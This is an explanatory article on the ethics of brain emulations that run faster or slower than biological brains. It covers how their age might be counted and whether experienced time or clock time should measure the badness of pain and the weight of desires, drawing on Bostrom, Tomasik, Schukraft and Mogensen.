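# Brain emulations that run faster than biological brains: age, time and moral status

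## Brain emulation, running speed and four ways to count age

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to work as that brain does. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but philosophers discuss the possibility, partly because a conscious emulation could experience far more or far less time than passes outside it. On a fast computer, it could live through ten years in a few weeks. On a slow one, a few weeks of its life could take ten years. Its operators could also switch it off for half a century and restart it without it noticing a gap. A biological person has a single age, which helps determine whether they may sign a contract, consent to surgery or be tried in a juvenile court. An emulation's age could be counted in several ways, and the results could differ by decades.

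### Scan, model, run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave brain emulation its standard form in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. Someone scans a brain in fine detail, turns the scan into a software model, and runs the model on a powerful enough computer.

The scan would very likely destroy the brain. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine technicians vitrifying the brain (cooling it into a glass-like solid), cutting it into thin slices and scanning them with automated microscopes. The images have to show every neuron, every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals another) and anything else that affects how the brain works.

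The next step is to turn the wiring map into a model. The map shows how neurons connect but not how they behave, so modellers have to add what neuroscientists know about each kind of neuron and synapse, such as how much input makes a neuron fire and how a synapse strengthens with use. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that structure alone leaves many of these values undetermined, so modellers also want recordings of the living brain at work.

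A computer then runs the model, updating every simulated part from one moment to the next. The emulation might inhabit a virtual world or control a robot body. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders would need to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, but not how the brain thinks. Thinking would emerge from the parts and rules, as it presumably does in the original brain. A team could therefore build a working emulation without knowing whether it was conscious, or why.

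The word "emulation" comes from computing. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of a program that imitates the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, by recreating its instruction set and timing, so that the old software runs on it unmodified. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. The difference matters for age because a chatbot that talks like a 10-year-old has not lived for ten years. Neuroscientists have not settled how much of the biology a model must include to count as an emulation.

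Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers have fully checked 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Scientists can already map all the synapses of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but it has 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* says a full map of human synapses is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates "likely a few decades" for a human emulation, and three to eight years for a complete fruit fly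 or larval zebrafish.

Headlines can make brain emulation seem further along than it is. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and its chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had "uploaded" a fly ("uploading" is the popular name for turning a brain into an emulation). Carboncopies Foundation objected that the walking and grooming were routines already present in the body's software, which the brain model merely switched on. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the publicity, describing about 140,000 simplified neurons, with learning, plasticity (lasting change in the connections) and hormonal change largely missing. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's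 *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), the project will train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people. The result will not be an emulation of any one of them.

### Moral status

Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who adapt their definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm, contrast a rock with a human being. Anyone may crush a rock without concern for the rock itself, but when it is wrong to steal from or kill a person, the act wrongs that person.

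They discuss two properties that might give a being moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience, or personhood, is a set of abilities that come with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. On their account, a sentient creature such as a mouse has some moral status, and a being that also has the sapience of a normal adult has the full moral status of a human being. Infants are a difficult case because they feel pain but cannot yet weigh reasons. Some philosophers grant them full moral status on other grounds, such as belonging to a kind that normally has these abilities.

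Nobody knows whether an emulation would be sentient. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of even emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. The ethics of fast and slow emulations therefore starts by assuming that a human emulation has experiences, and has them in something like the human way. On that assumption, age will seldom determine whether an emulation counts morally, just as a schoolgirl and a pensioner count equally. But we ordinarily use age to decide which decisions to leave to people and which protections to give them, and this becomes difficult when an emulation has several ages.

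### The speed factor

Sandberg and Bostrom regard an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour as the original, even at a different speed. The same software model can pass through the same states faster on one machine than on another.

Call the speed factor *k*. It is the number of seconds of simulated brain activity that pass in one second of clock time, meaning time by an ordinary clock beside the computer. At *k* = 1 the emulation keeps pace with a biological brain. The time that it lives through is then

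experienced time = *k* × running time

where running time is the clock time during which the emulation is actually running. If the operators change the speed, each stretch of running time *t* has its own *k*, and the stretches add up:

experienced age = age at the scan + *k*₁*t*₁ + *k*₂*t*₂ + …

If the speed varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral of *k* over clock time. A pause adds nothing, because *k* is then zero. Suppose that in one year an emulation runs at *k* = 10 for 30 days, is off for 300, and runs at *k* = 1 for the remaining 35. It has lived through 300 + 0 + 35 = 335 days.

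Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with an emulation that runs at *k* = 1,000 and watches the outside world through a camera. When somebody drops a coffee mug, the emulation has time to finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails as it watches the mug sink slowly towards the floor. One second outside is 1,000 seconds for the emulation, or about 17 minutes, so a fall from table height, which takes around 0.4 seconds, lasts between six and seven minutes. Without the camera, the emulation might have no way to tell that it was running fast, because in a virtual room that ran at the same speed, clocks and mugs would seem to tick and fall at their usual speed.

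Running an emulation faster is different from making time seem to drag, as it does in a waiting room. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who call experienced time "subjective time", distinguish it from a person's sense of how much time has passed. Someone who believes it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two is mistaken about the time, but their brain has run at its usual speed. A stimulant may make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. Even in a brain on cocaine, they suggest, the basic operations of the neurons probably do not change speed much. More likely, the drug makes the mind jump from thought to thought and spend less time on each.

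Nothing of that kind happens at *k* = 1,000. Every operation in the model speeds up together, so each thought gets its full share of processing and a thousand times as much thinking fits into an hour. An emulation can still misjudge time in the usual ways. At *k* = 100, for example, it could sit through one dull simulated afternoon and believe it had lasted as long as two.

An engineer could therefore read an emulation's experienced time off a log, whatever the emulation believes about it. Felt duration, which is how long an experience feels while it lasts, is a separate notion. The mug example assumes that felt duration grows in proportion to *k*, which is natural, but the formula does not prove it.

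### Four ages and three people

"Age" could mean four things. Calendar age is the number of years since the birth of the person whose brain was scanned. Run age is the clock time since someone first started this particular emulation or copy. Experienced age is the sum given above. Developmental age is the stage of maturity that a brain, biological or emulated, has reached. A biological person has no run age. Their calendar age and experienced age are equal, and their developmental age follows these loosely, since some 15-year-olds are more mature than others. Three invented people show how much these measures can differ.

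Ana is 10 when a laboratory scans her brain. The laboratory starts the emulation immediately and runs it at *k* = 100 for 36.5 days, so she experiences 3,650 days, or ten years. She is then 10.1 years old by the calendar and 20 by experience. Her developmental age depends on what the model simulates. If it includes the slow biological changes that turn a child's brain into an adult's, ten experienced years might make her an adult. If it includes only enough plasticity to form memories, she may have twenty years of memories in a brain that is otherwise still a 10-year-old's.

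Ben is scanned at 30, and the file sits in storage for 50 years before an operator starts it. His calendar age is then 80 and his experienced age is 30, and to him the scan seems to have just happened. He runs at *k* = 1 for a year, and then the operators copy him. Both Bens now have a calendar age of 81 and an experienced age of 31, because a copy's experienced age includes everything its source lived through before the copying. They differ only in run age, which is zero for the copy and one year for the Ben it was copied from. These ages don't determine whether the copy is Ben or somebody else with Ben's memories, which is a question about personal identity.

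Clara is 16 at her scan, and her operators run her at *k* = 1/100 for ten years. She lives through 36.5 days, the same time Ana's laboratory waited while Ana lived through ten years. Clara's calendar age is now 26 and her experienced age is 16.1. An hour's conversation with a visitor lasts 36 seconds for her. Developmentally she is still about 16, since five weeks would not change even a living teenager's brain much.

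| | Since the scan | Calendar age | Run age | Experienced age | Developmental age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36.5 days at *k* = 100 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 20 | Unknown |
| Ben, on restarting | 50 years in storage | 80 | 0 | 30 | Adult |
| Ben, a year later | The same, then 1 year at *k* = 1 | 81 | 1 | 31 | Adult |
| Ben's new copy | The same, then copied | 81 | 0 | 31 | Adult |
| Clara | 10 years at *k* = 1/100 | 26 | 10 | 16.1 | About 16 |

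Psychologists use the term "subjective age" for how old a person feels, which differs from all of these. A healthy woman of 70 may well say she feels about 55. An emulation could have a subjective age in this sense too. Ana might feel 12 or 40, and we could not predict which from *k*.

Law and custom have not had to choose among the four measures, because a birth certificate has worked well enough for all of them. It would not be enough for Ana, Ben and Clara. Ana has 20 years of experience but is a child by her birth certificate, so it is unclear whether she may refuse a change to her own software. It is also unclear whether Clara may vote, whether Ben draws a pension, and whether his copy draws another. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that experienced time is the measure that counts wherever the length of an experience matters in itself. We might use that principle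 to compare an hour of pain at *k* = 100 with an hour of pain at *k* = 1, but it is much less clear that it applies to votes or pensions. There is no obvious reason to use a single measure for all of these questions, so we have to decide which measure should govern which kind of treatment.

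## The view that experienced time is what counts

The few philosophers who have written about fast minds mostly assume that experienced time is the right measure of how long something good or bad lasts. On this view, if an emulation running at *k* = 100 has a toothache for an hour by the clock, it has had 100 hours of toothache. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who call experienced time "subjective duration", state the idea as the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. It applies to "cases where the duration of an experience is of basic normative significance", where "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

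The principle applies only to durations that have basic significance, meaning they matter for their own sake, as the length of a toothache does. It does not apply to a library's three-week loan period, which matters only because other readers are waiting for the book.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give no argument for the principle. They point out that human brains all run at about the same speed, so people have never had to choose between subjective and objective time in ordinary ethics. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, criticizes writers for usually noticing that the two can differ and then choosing subjective time without argument. Arguments for the view exist, but they are scattered, and the strongest case has to combine several of them.

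### Whether experience speeds up with the computer

The view assumes that a faster emulation has more experience per hour. Someone might instead suppose that an experience takes the same clock time however fast the computer runs.

An emulation running at *k* = 1/10 takes ten times as long as a person to register a question and work out a reply. If its experience ran at the normal human rate, it would experience answering before it had produced an answer, and perhaps before the questioner had finished asking. *The Subject in Subjective Time* compares this to jet lag and treats it as absurd. To avoid this result, we only have to accept that the experience of reacting to something goes along with the brain process that produces the reaction. If that process slows down tenfold, so does the experience, and by the same reasoning the two speed up together.

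A sceptic could still say that our experience of time depends on some special process that no computer can speed up. The thesis's answer is that the most likely limits, such as the speed of light, restrict how fast a mind can run but not how slowly, and a single slow mind is enough to show that experienced time and clock time can differ. That seems right, though it does not prove that experienced time stays exactly proportional to *k* at very high speeds.

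The thesis also rejects the argument that Einstein abolished objective time and so left only experienced time. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long an event lasts, but they agree on proper time, which is the time that elapses along an object's own path. The clock beside the computer measures proper time. Clock time is therefore a real alternative to experienced time, and the case for experienced time has to be a moral one.

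### Bostrom's argument from desire

The most developed argument, in Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, is about desires rather than pains. Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that it is good for people to get what they want, and he counts a desire as satisfied if what the person wanted happens, even if they never find out. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that a pleasure is twice as good if it lasts twice as long. Bostrom asks whether a desire likewise counts for more the longer someone has held it.

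In his main example, Alice and Bob come into existence, live for two hours each and die, and they are alike in every morally relevant way. Alice spends her whole life wanting a certain wall to be yellow. Bob spends his first hour wanting it to be blue and his second wanting it to be green. Long after they are dead, a painter who cares only about their desires has to choose one colour for the wall.

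If duration made no difference, the three colours would be equally good, since each satisfies one desire and frustrates two. Bostrom thinks yellow is better because it gives Alice everything she wanted, whereas blue gives Bob only half of what he wanted. Calling those outcomes equally good would count Bob's half-satisfaction as heavily as Alice's complete satisfaction, although he and Alice are moral equals. Giving Bob more weight because he has two desires to satisfy would mean that people gain moral weight by changing their minds. Someone whose favourite colour drifted smoothly from blue to green would then have infinitely many desires and outweigh a thousand Alices.

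The painter might instead go by what each person wanted last, which would leave green and yellow tied. Bostrom again uses relativity to object. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events have already happened, so they could disagree about which of Bob's desires was his latest. How much we owed him would then depend on how fast we were travelling, and we could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough.

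To get from "longer counts for more" to a formula, Bostrom cuts each life into short stretches of experienced time, which he calls point-individuals. If each one lasts a minute, 120 of them want yellow, 60 want blue and 60 want green. He then proposes that we give equal weight to point-individuals that are alike in all relevant ways, just as we do with people. The weight of the desire for some outcome *P* becomes a sum over every minute in which anybody holds it:

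weight of *P* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

Each *r* stands for whatever else matters about the desire in that minute, such as how strong and how well informed it is. If *r* stays the same throughout, the weight is *r* times the number of minutes, so it is proportional to how long the desire lasts. This step is easier to challenge than the earlier ones, because we owe Alice and Bob equal concern as people, and it is not obvious that we owe it to minutes.

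So far, clock time would work just as well, because Alice and Bob run at the same speed. Bostrom first argues for experienced time by considering pauses. Ben's file sat in storage for 50 years. If clock time counted, everything he wanted on the day of his scan would have gained 50 years of extra weight, although he thought and felt nothing in the meantime. On the same assumption, Bostrom says, a biological person who wants to be made king could fall into a dreamless sleep for many millennia and wake with a claim strong enough to outweigh everyone else's objections, which is absurd.

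Bostrom then extends the argument from pauses to speeds. A slow emulation is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every step of the computation. If pauses add nothing, only the steps count, and the number of steps per hour is proportional to *k*. A desire that an emulation holds for clock time *t* therefore has weight *r* × *k* × *t*. Clara ran for ten years at *k* = 1/100, so her wishes have 36.5 days of weight.

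Anyone who rejects this needs a moral difference between one long pause and billions of tiny ones. There may be one, because a 50-year pause interrupts an experience, whereas a single experience takes a computer many steps, so the gaps between steps could be part of how the experience unfolds. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious machines, raises a related puzzle from the philosopher Derek Shiller. If we pause a computation halfway through an experience and leave it for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch across the gap, or does the subject feel nothing? Standard models of digital computation don't settle this, because they define a computation by its steps, regardless of how long each step takes.

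The same paper reports a proposal that correct timing is sometimes part of what a system has to compute. If that were true of brains, a very slow emulation might not be doing the same thing as the original brain, and Bostrom's equivalence would fail. The equivalence might still hold if the timing that matters is relative to the surroundings, since an emulation in a virtual world slowed to match would preserve that relative timing.

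Bostrom's measure does not assign less experienced time to minds in which little seems to happen. A meditator who holds one unchanging idea for an hour still lives through an hour, because neurons have to keep working to sustain the idea. A slow-witted person has no less experienced time than a quick-witted one, since each thought may take up more of it.

The argument has an awkward consequence for latent desires. Bostrom calls a desire active while it is present in someone's mind and latent otherwise. Most of our desires are latent most of the time, including, usually, the desire to stay alive. If no experienced time passes for a sleeper or a paused emulation, their latent desires gain no weight during the gap. But suppose Joe wants to visit the moon, and this desire is latent both while he sleeps dreamlessly and while he dreams about chess. It would be odd if it counted for nothing in the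 first case and for a lot in the second. Bostrom concludes that latent desires probably have no weight at all.

This seems to imply that deleting Ben's file while he is in storage would be fine. Bostrom has two answers to such cases. First, deleting Ben would frustrate the active desires he had before the scan and those he will have if he restarts. Second, many things he never specifically wanted, such as continuing to exist, are necessary for things he did want. Even so, Bostrom admits that someone who accepts this much may be tempted to say that the quality of experience was what mattered all along. For pain and pleasure, that is the more natural basis for the view.

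### Telling from the inside

Tomasik (2013), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, makes an argument about experience itself. In one thought experiment, doctors put you to sleep, make an atom-for-atom copy of you and lay the copy on an identical table. When you wake up, you cannot tell whether you are the original or the copy. Under Tomasik's Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, which generalises from this case, two versions of your brain should count equally in morals if you might be either one and "can't subjectively tell which one you are". "Subjectively" rules out looking in a mirror or asking the doctors.

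In *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, Tomasik applies the idea to speed. For a brain running twice as fast, one minute of toothache by the clock is indistinguishable from two minutes in the slower version, if we ignore the fact that the outside world would seem to slow down. By the criterion, the two toothaches are equally bad. The same reasoning makes an hour of pain at *k* = 1,000 as bad as 1,000 hours of the same pain at normal speed, and therefore far worse than one hour at normal speed.

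This is probably the most persuasive argument for the view, because in it we compare two runs of the same program and have to say what the sufferer would find better about the shorter one. But it assumes that a difference nobody could detect from the inside cannot make a pain worse, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects that premise.

Tomasik himself doubts the criterion because it refers to "you", which assumes that we already know which computations are you and how many of you there are. In a critique he added in 2016, he also asks what it means to tell the difference. If it means making a correct statement, a person who has lost the ability to speak could never do it. These problems are less serious for a change of speed than for most of his other cases, because both runs go through the same states in the same order.

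Tomasik also allows that someone could give clock time a little weight, and treat a mind that runs ten times as fast as only eight times as important. One reason could be that the electrons in a computer move at the same speed whether its program runs quickly or slowly. He cares less about a mind's beliefs about time than about its actual processing speed, though he accepts that someone could care about both to some degree. For example, he does not think we should treat a mind programmed to believe it had lived for trillions of years like one that really had.

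### An hour of pain at *k* = 1,000

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose, for discussion, that duration is one of the ways the quantity of experience can vary. They define duration as clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. They also suggest that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience.

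Speed therefore makes no difference to how much an emulation suffers when the program determines how long the pain lasts in experienced time. A headache that lasts one experienced hour involves the same suffering at any *k*, although at *k* = 1,000 it is over in 3.6 seconds of clock time. Speed matters when something outside the program determines how long the pain lasts, such as how long a technician takes to arrive. If the technician takes one clock hour, an emulation running at *k* = 1,000 suffers for 1,000 experienced hours, or about 42 days.

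| Who is in pain | Clock time | Experienced time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| A thousand humans | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| One emulation at *k* = 1,000, waiting for help | 1 hour | About 42 days | 1,000 hours |
| One emulation at *k* = 1,000, with a one-hour headache | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Suppose a technician can end the pain of both a human and the fast emulation, but can treat only one at a time. The two pains are equally intense. Each minute of waiting adds 1,000 experienced minutes of pain for the emulation and one for the human. If treating the human takes one minute, the technician should treat the emulation first unless that would take more than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Many people will find this hard to accept, but it follows from adding up experienced pain. A better option is often to pause the emulation,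 if the technician can do so safely. Its pain then stops at once, and the technician can treat the human first without adding to the pain of either.

If the fast emulation and a thousand humans are all in equal pain for one clock hour, a simple sum gives the same total for the emulation as for the humans. Many of us would still help the emulation first, because six weeks of continuous pain for one person seems worse than an hour each for a thousand people. Six weeks of pain also brings despair and exhaustion in a way that an hour does not. The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time gives the length of each pain, but to decide whom to help we also need a view about how to add pains up across people.

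If lives are at stake, the principle helps even less. Suppose we can keep either the emulation or the thousand humans alive for one more clock year. Either choice yields 1,000 experienced years. But if we choose the emulation, a thousand people die rather than one, and the length of an experience doesn't measure how bad a death is.

A mind that gets so much more out of each hour could have very large claims on other people's resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a being a utility monster, a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways such a being could arise, including faster running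 speed, easy copying and more intense pleasures. They think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. That comparison is rough, since a computer may need many ticks to update one simulated neuron.

At *k* = 1,000, one more year on the computer gives an emulation a thousand more years of life. But Shulman and Bostrom cite economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed takes close to double the hardware, until the technology nears its limits. So the hardware for one emulation at *k* = 1,000 could instead run roughly a thousand at *k* = 1, and the total amount of experience would be about the same.

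Speed makes more difference to who gets the benefit. Some philosophers hold that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create extra happy people. On their view, starting a thousand new emulations does no good in itself, but speeding up an existing one may do a great deal of good. Humans who share a power supply with such a mind might reasonably worry about losing resources to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the rest, which could still be far more than humans have today if digital minds made the world rich enough.

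### What animals can tell us

Nobody can yet test any of this on an emulation, but animals might differ in how fast they experience the world. Jason Schukraft investigated the question in 2020 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. He thinks there is about a 70% chance of morally relevant differences between species, by which he means that some animals have experiences at least twice as fast as some others do for at least half of their waking lives. He suggests that songbirds and honeybees may have between two and ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

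Schukraft also gives a moral argument. When we judge how bad an electric shock is for an animal, we care about how intense it feels to the animal, not about the voltage. He asks why duration shouldn't depend on the subject too, if intensity does. *The Subject in Subjective Time* finds this argument incomplete. Duration seems to matter because it measures how much of an experience there is, and the comparison with intensity does not explain why the subject's own measure of that amount is the right one. The thesis suggests that we should think of well-being as something that happens to a subject, not as a quantity of value that fills stretches of time. On this view, when a subject experiences more time, more well-being or suffering happens to that same subject.

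Schukraft is trying to measure felt duration, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns the amount of processing that a mind goes through. Bostrom warns that happy hours should not count for less just because they seem to pass quickly. In an emulation, felt duration and the amount of processing plausibly rise together, since every process in the model speeds up at once, but in animals one could easily change without the other.

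The most commonly cited evidence is critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Researchers measure it by training an animal to choose between flickering and steady lights, or by recording the electrical response of its retina. The human threshold is around 60 flashes per second. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, also by Schukraft, gives figures of about 15 for leatherback turtles, 80 for dogs and 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small insect-eating bird. The flycatcher's high threshold could be taken to mean that it experiences the world in slow motion compared with humans.

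The threshold directly measures how finely an animal's visual system divides up time. Schukraft sees some reason to think that finer division goes with faster experience, because an animal that has to make conscious decisions about fast-moving things would benefit from a faster mind as well as faster eyes. But much of animals' fast behavior may not be conscious. We pull a hand off a hot stove before we feel the pain, and a tsetse fly's fast reactions may be mostly hard-wired. Tomasik points out that swordfish can raise their threshold by warming their eyes, which need not speed up the rest of the brain. Our own threshold also falls in dim light, but people don't think that time speeds up when it does.

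In one experiment that Schukraft describes, the neuroscientist David Eagleman and two colleagues tested whether frightening events really slow time down. They had 20 people watch a rapidly alternating display while falling 31 metres at an amusement park in Dallas. The participants judged their own falls to have lasted 36% longer than other people's, but they were no better at reading the display. Fear may only change how people remember the time, or it may change experience in a way that flicker tests miss. The participants may also not have been frightened enough, because they knew they were safe. Another study found that just before people reach for something, flicker seems slower to them and they get better at spotting rapidly presented letters.

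Schukraft gives a 71% chance that species differ in how fast they experience time and, if they do, a 55% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track the difference under ideal conditions. Multiplying these gives a 39% chance that both are true. The percentages are personal judgements and mainly show how uncertain he is. At *k* = 2, a human emulation with a good enough camera would have a flicker threshold of about 120 flashes per second, and we would know that this was because its whole brain was running at double speed. In an animal, we see only the high threshold and have to guess whether the rest of the brain is faster too.

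### Desires about the outside world, and moral status

The view is most convincing for pains and pleasures. It is much less convincing for desires about the outside world, although Bostrom's argument started with one. Suppose that a town has to decide whether to keep a statue. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 spends an hour wanting it to stay, and 999 residents spend the same hour wanting it gone, just as strongly. By Bostrom's formula the emulation wins by 1,000 to 999. That seems wrong, or at least in need of much more argument. Running faster makes an emulation in pain feel more pain in the same hour, but here it only adds more wanting, which doesn't make the statue any more valuable to the emulation. Since Bostrom thinks that only active desires count, the formula also gives more weight to people who brood over what they want than to people who want it just as much but have other things on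 their minds.

Bostrom tests his principle on the case of Simbad, a sailor who has wanted a burial at sea all his life but decides in his last week that he would rather lie next to his wife in the churchyard. The principle seems to favor the desire he held longer, which is not what most of us would want. Bostrom replies that other things are rarely equal. The later wish may be better informed, or we may owe it to Simbad to carry out his last instructions. If we stipulate that no such consideration applies, he accepts that the sea burial is the best choice for someone whose only aim is to satisfy desires. He also mentions, without developing it, a version of the theory that divides the weight of a desire by the length of the person's life. Under that version, a fast emulation's lifelong wish would count for no more than a human's.

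A longer experienced life also does not give anyone a higher moral status. Schukraft sees no interesting connection between the speed of experience and self-awareness, autonomy or most of the other traits that philosophers have proposed as grounds for status, though speed could matter on theories that tie status to how much welfare a being can have. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a super-beneficiary from a "super-patient", a being whose interests count for more because its status is higher. A fast emulation could be a super-beneficiary without being a super-patient. In Bostrom's example, long-lived people are entitled to more bread over their lives than people who die young, but only because they are alive to be fed on more days.

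Beings with equal moral status can still have unequal claims. Bostrom and Shulman give the example that we might offer a life-saving treatment to a younger patient before an older one, because the younger one has more to gain. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 could have a strong claim to another year of computer time for the same reason. Ana has lived through ten years in 36.5 days, but her moral status is the same as it was on the day of her scan.

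## The view that felt duration does not matter in itself

An hour of pain at *k* = 1,000 is as bad as 1,000 hours only if the sufferer's own time is the right measure of a pain's length. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that we have no good reason to believe that it is. He rejects the claim that a pain is worse for someone because it feels longer, when its intensity, its clock duration and everything else that matters stay the same. He focuses on pain for simplicity but conjectures that the same is true of pleasure.

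Mogensen challenges people who think felt duration matters to say what it is, and why we should care about it once we know what it is. He does not claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure. In an earlier working paper, *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), he calls clock time the natural alternative and thinks it more plausible than it first appears. But he also gives some credence to the idea that neither measure matters fundamentally, and that something other than time explains why longer pains are worse.

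### Judged and felt duration

Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but believes, both during the pain and afterwards, that it lasted only five. The mistake does not make them better off. Judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, therefore cannot be what makes a pain worse. If subjective duration matters, the kind that matters must be felt duration, the experience of time passing quickly or slowly.

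Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration, but there is some evidence that felt duration is separate from it. When people listen to sounds of up to half a minute, how fast time seems to pass is unrelated to how long they estimate the sound lasted. For longer periods the two are related. People with depression often feel that time drags, yet their estimates of duration do not differ significantly from other people's. Reports of the feeling can also mislead, because someone who says the evening flew by may only have looked at a clock and found it was later than they thought.

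Fast emulations pose a further problem, because time would probably not feel slow to them. Mogensen points out that to any mind perceiving the world in its normal way, time seems to pass neither fast nor slowly. So asking a hummingbird, if it could answer, or an emulation at *k* = 1,000 would tell us little. He suggests finding out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and then checking whether its normal level differs in other minds. He examines two candidates for what changes and allows that each may be right about some cases.

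### The speed of thought

A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such experiences by the speed of thought. On their account, we are aware of outside events and our own thinking at the same time. In an emergency our thoughts speed up, so more of them fit into the skid and it seems longer. In interviews with people who had been in life-threatening danger, most reported thinking faster.

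Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of felt duration, but he denies that a longer felt duration makes a pain worse. Suppose two people burn their hands equally badly for ten seconds, and one of them has racing thoughts. Those thoughts might bring dread or draw attention to the burn, but then they would make the pain more intense, and the comparison is meant to hold intensity fixed. Without such side effects, it is hard to see why the burn would be worse just because the person's thoughts move quickly relative to outside events.

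Someone could object that a description of pain as firing neurons also leaves us unmoved, yet nobody concludes that pain is unimportant. Mogensen replies that we know what pain is like from having it, whereas our grasp of felt duration is so weak that we need a theory to understand what it is. If the best theory describes something we don't care about, we should doubt that we had a good reason to care before. He adds that there may be no natural unit for an amount of thought, so comparing very different minds could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This second difficulty does not affect emulations much, since an emulated human has the same kinds of thoughts as a biological one.

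### Perceptual frames and the limit of 1 + *y*/*x*

The other account holds that experience comes in separate frames. People can see a spinning disc turn backwards in steady light, as wheels do in films, which suggests that vision samples the scene at intervals. In a 2020 experiment, Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain updates what we see in fixed windows of time, but the evidence for frames remains disputed.

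The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that every frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer if it takes up more frames. Mogensen objects to the seemingly obvious inference that more frames of pain mean more pain. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, he argues, and counting frames gives absurd results for it. We would have to say that a minute of its pain contains no definite number of frames, infinitely many, or exactly one. If it contains one, eight hours of unbroken pain would be no worse for that mind than one second of it.

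He considers two other reasons why frames might matter. One is that shorter frames capture brief peaks of pain that longer frames would average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8. Its total badness over two moments is 4 + 64 = 68. A mind that averaged the two intensities would feel 5 both times, for a total of 25 + 25 = 50. But nobody knows whether longer frames do average pain, and the argument does not apply to steady pain.

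The remaining possibility is that pain flickers on and off too quickly for us to notice. Say that each conscious percept, or burst of pain, lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*. The share of the time that pain fills is then

*x* / (*x* + *y*)

Now suppose that speeding up the frames shortens the gaps but leaves the bursts as long as before. The most this can do is close the gaps completely, so that pain fills all of the time. Dividing 1 by the original share gives the largest possible increase:

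(*x* + *y*) / *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

If *x* is 40 and *y* is 10, pain ordinarily fills 48 minutes of each hour. Closing the gaps adds the other 12 minutes and makes the pain 1.25 times as bad. If *x* is 10 and *y* is 40, closing the gaps can make the pain at most 5 times as bad. We don't know the real values, or even whether there are gaps. But for an emulation at *k* = 1,000 to suffer 1,000 times as much per hour as a human, *y* would have to be at least 999 times *x*. Humans in apparently constant pain would then feel it for at most 3.6 seconds of every hour.

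Even this limit may be too high for emulations. If everything in the model speeds up together, the bursts shrink as much as the gaps. At *k* = 1,000, bursts of 40 milliseconds and gaps of 10 milliseconds become 0.04 and 0.01 milliseconds. Pain still fills 80% of the time, so the hour is no worse than before. Mogensen knows of no reason to think the bursts would keep their length. He also points out that this explanation still measures pain by clock time, because extra frames are bad only if they fill more of that time with pain.

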